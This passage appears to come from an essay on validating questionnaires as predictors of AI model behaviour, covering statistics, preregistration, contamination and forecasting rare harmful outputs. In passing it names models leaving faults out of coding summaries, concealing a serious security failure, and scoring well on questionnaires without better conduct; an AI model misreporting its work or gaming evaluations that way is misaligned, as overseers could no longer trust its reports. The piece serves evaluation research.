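A few samples of the behaviour itself would be a harder baseline for the questionnaire to beat. With the spread assumed earlier, a model's rate on five faulty programs accounts for about 34% of the variance in models' true rates. Adding a questionnaire that correlates .35 with the true rates raises this to 40%, while adding five more faulty programs instead would raise it to 51%.

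### Fixing the analysis and testing new models

Researchers who test enough combinations can easily find a significant correlation by chance. Five scales and four outcomes give 20 correlations. If none is real and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Yet only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

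The solution is to publish a plan before collecting data. Contreras published one that included, for example, a rule excluding models that refused more than 40% of the items, and listed every later departure from it. The plan for the coding study should name one questionnaire score, one outcome, the information the questionnaire has to improve on, and the smallest improvement worth having. Under the assumptions above, predicting a model's true rate from five faulty programs would give a typical error of 12.2 points, and adding the questionnaire would reduce this to 11.7. A company might well decide in advance that a half-point improvement is too small.

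The researchers should then fit the prediction equation on some developers' models and test it on other developers' models. If they divided the models at random, closely related models would end up in both groups, and the equation's predictions would look more accurate than they are.

The last test applies the same items, scoring and equation to models released after the study. Some items and tasks should stay unpublished, because new models may have been trained on the published ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly list independence between the test data and the models as a condition for generalising from a benchmark.

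A questionnaire that predicts behaviour may also stop doing so. If companies start buying models based on their answers, developers will have a reason to train better answers, which is cheaper than training better conduct. Kane notes that the consequences of using a score count for or against that use, and that the evidence needed can change over time. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the validation study on later models.

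### Whether to observe the behaviour instead

A school has a reason to use a questionnaire that predicts how a pupil will do next year, because it can't observe that yet. But a company can give a coding model a hundred tasks this afternoon and read the summaries. When a behaviour is common and easy to test, the option of observing it directly seems to me a decisive objection to questionnaires, even well-validated ones.

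Rare behaviours are harder to observe. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of showing it even once, but a billion conversations with users would include about 100,000 cases. Other behaviours are expensive to test, such as how an agent handles a month-long project.

Researchers can forecast even rare behaviours from a model's outputs, without a questionnaire. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce a harmful output, even when that probability was very small. The highest probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could extrapolate from a small test to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse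 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the test queries resemble the ones that users will send, and a factor of ten is a wide margin, but no questionnaire has a comparable record.

A questionnaire is also harder to validate when the behaviour it should predict is rare. To observe 40 cases of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, researchers would need about 400,000 conversations per model, or 34 million for 86 models. They could instead validate the questionnaire on a more common behaviour, such as leaving a fault out of a summary, but they would then need evidence that it also predicts the rare one, such as concealing a serious security failure.

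A questionnaire is easier to justify when a behaviour is expensive to test but not rare. Researchers could run month-long projects once, with a large group of models, and then use the questionnaire to decide which later models to test for that long.
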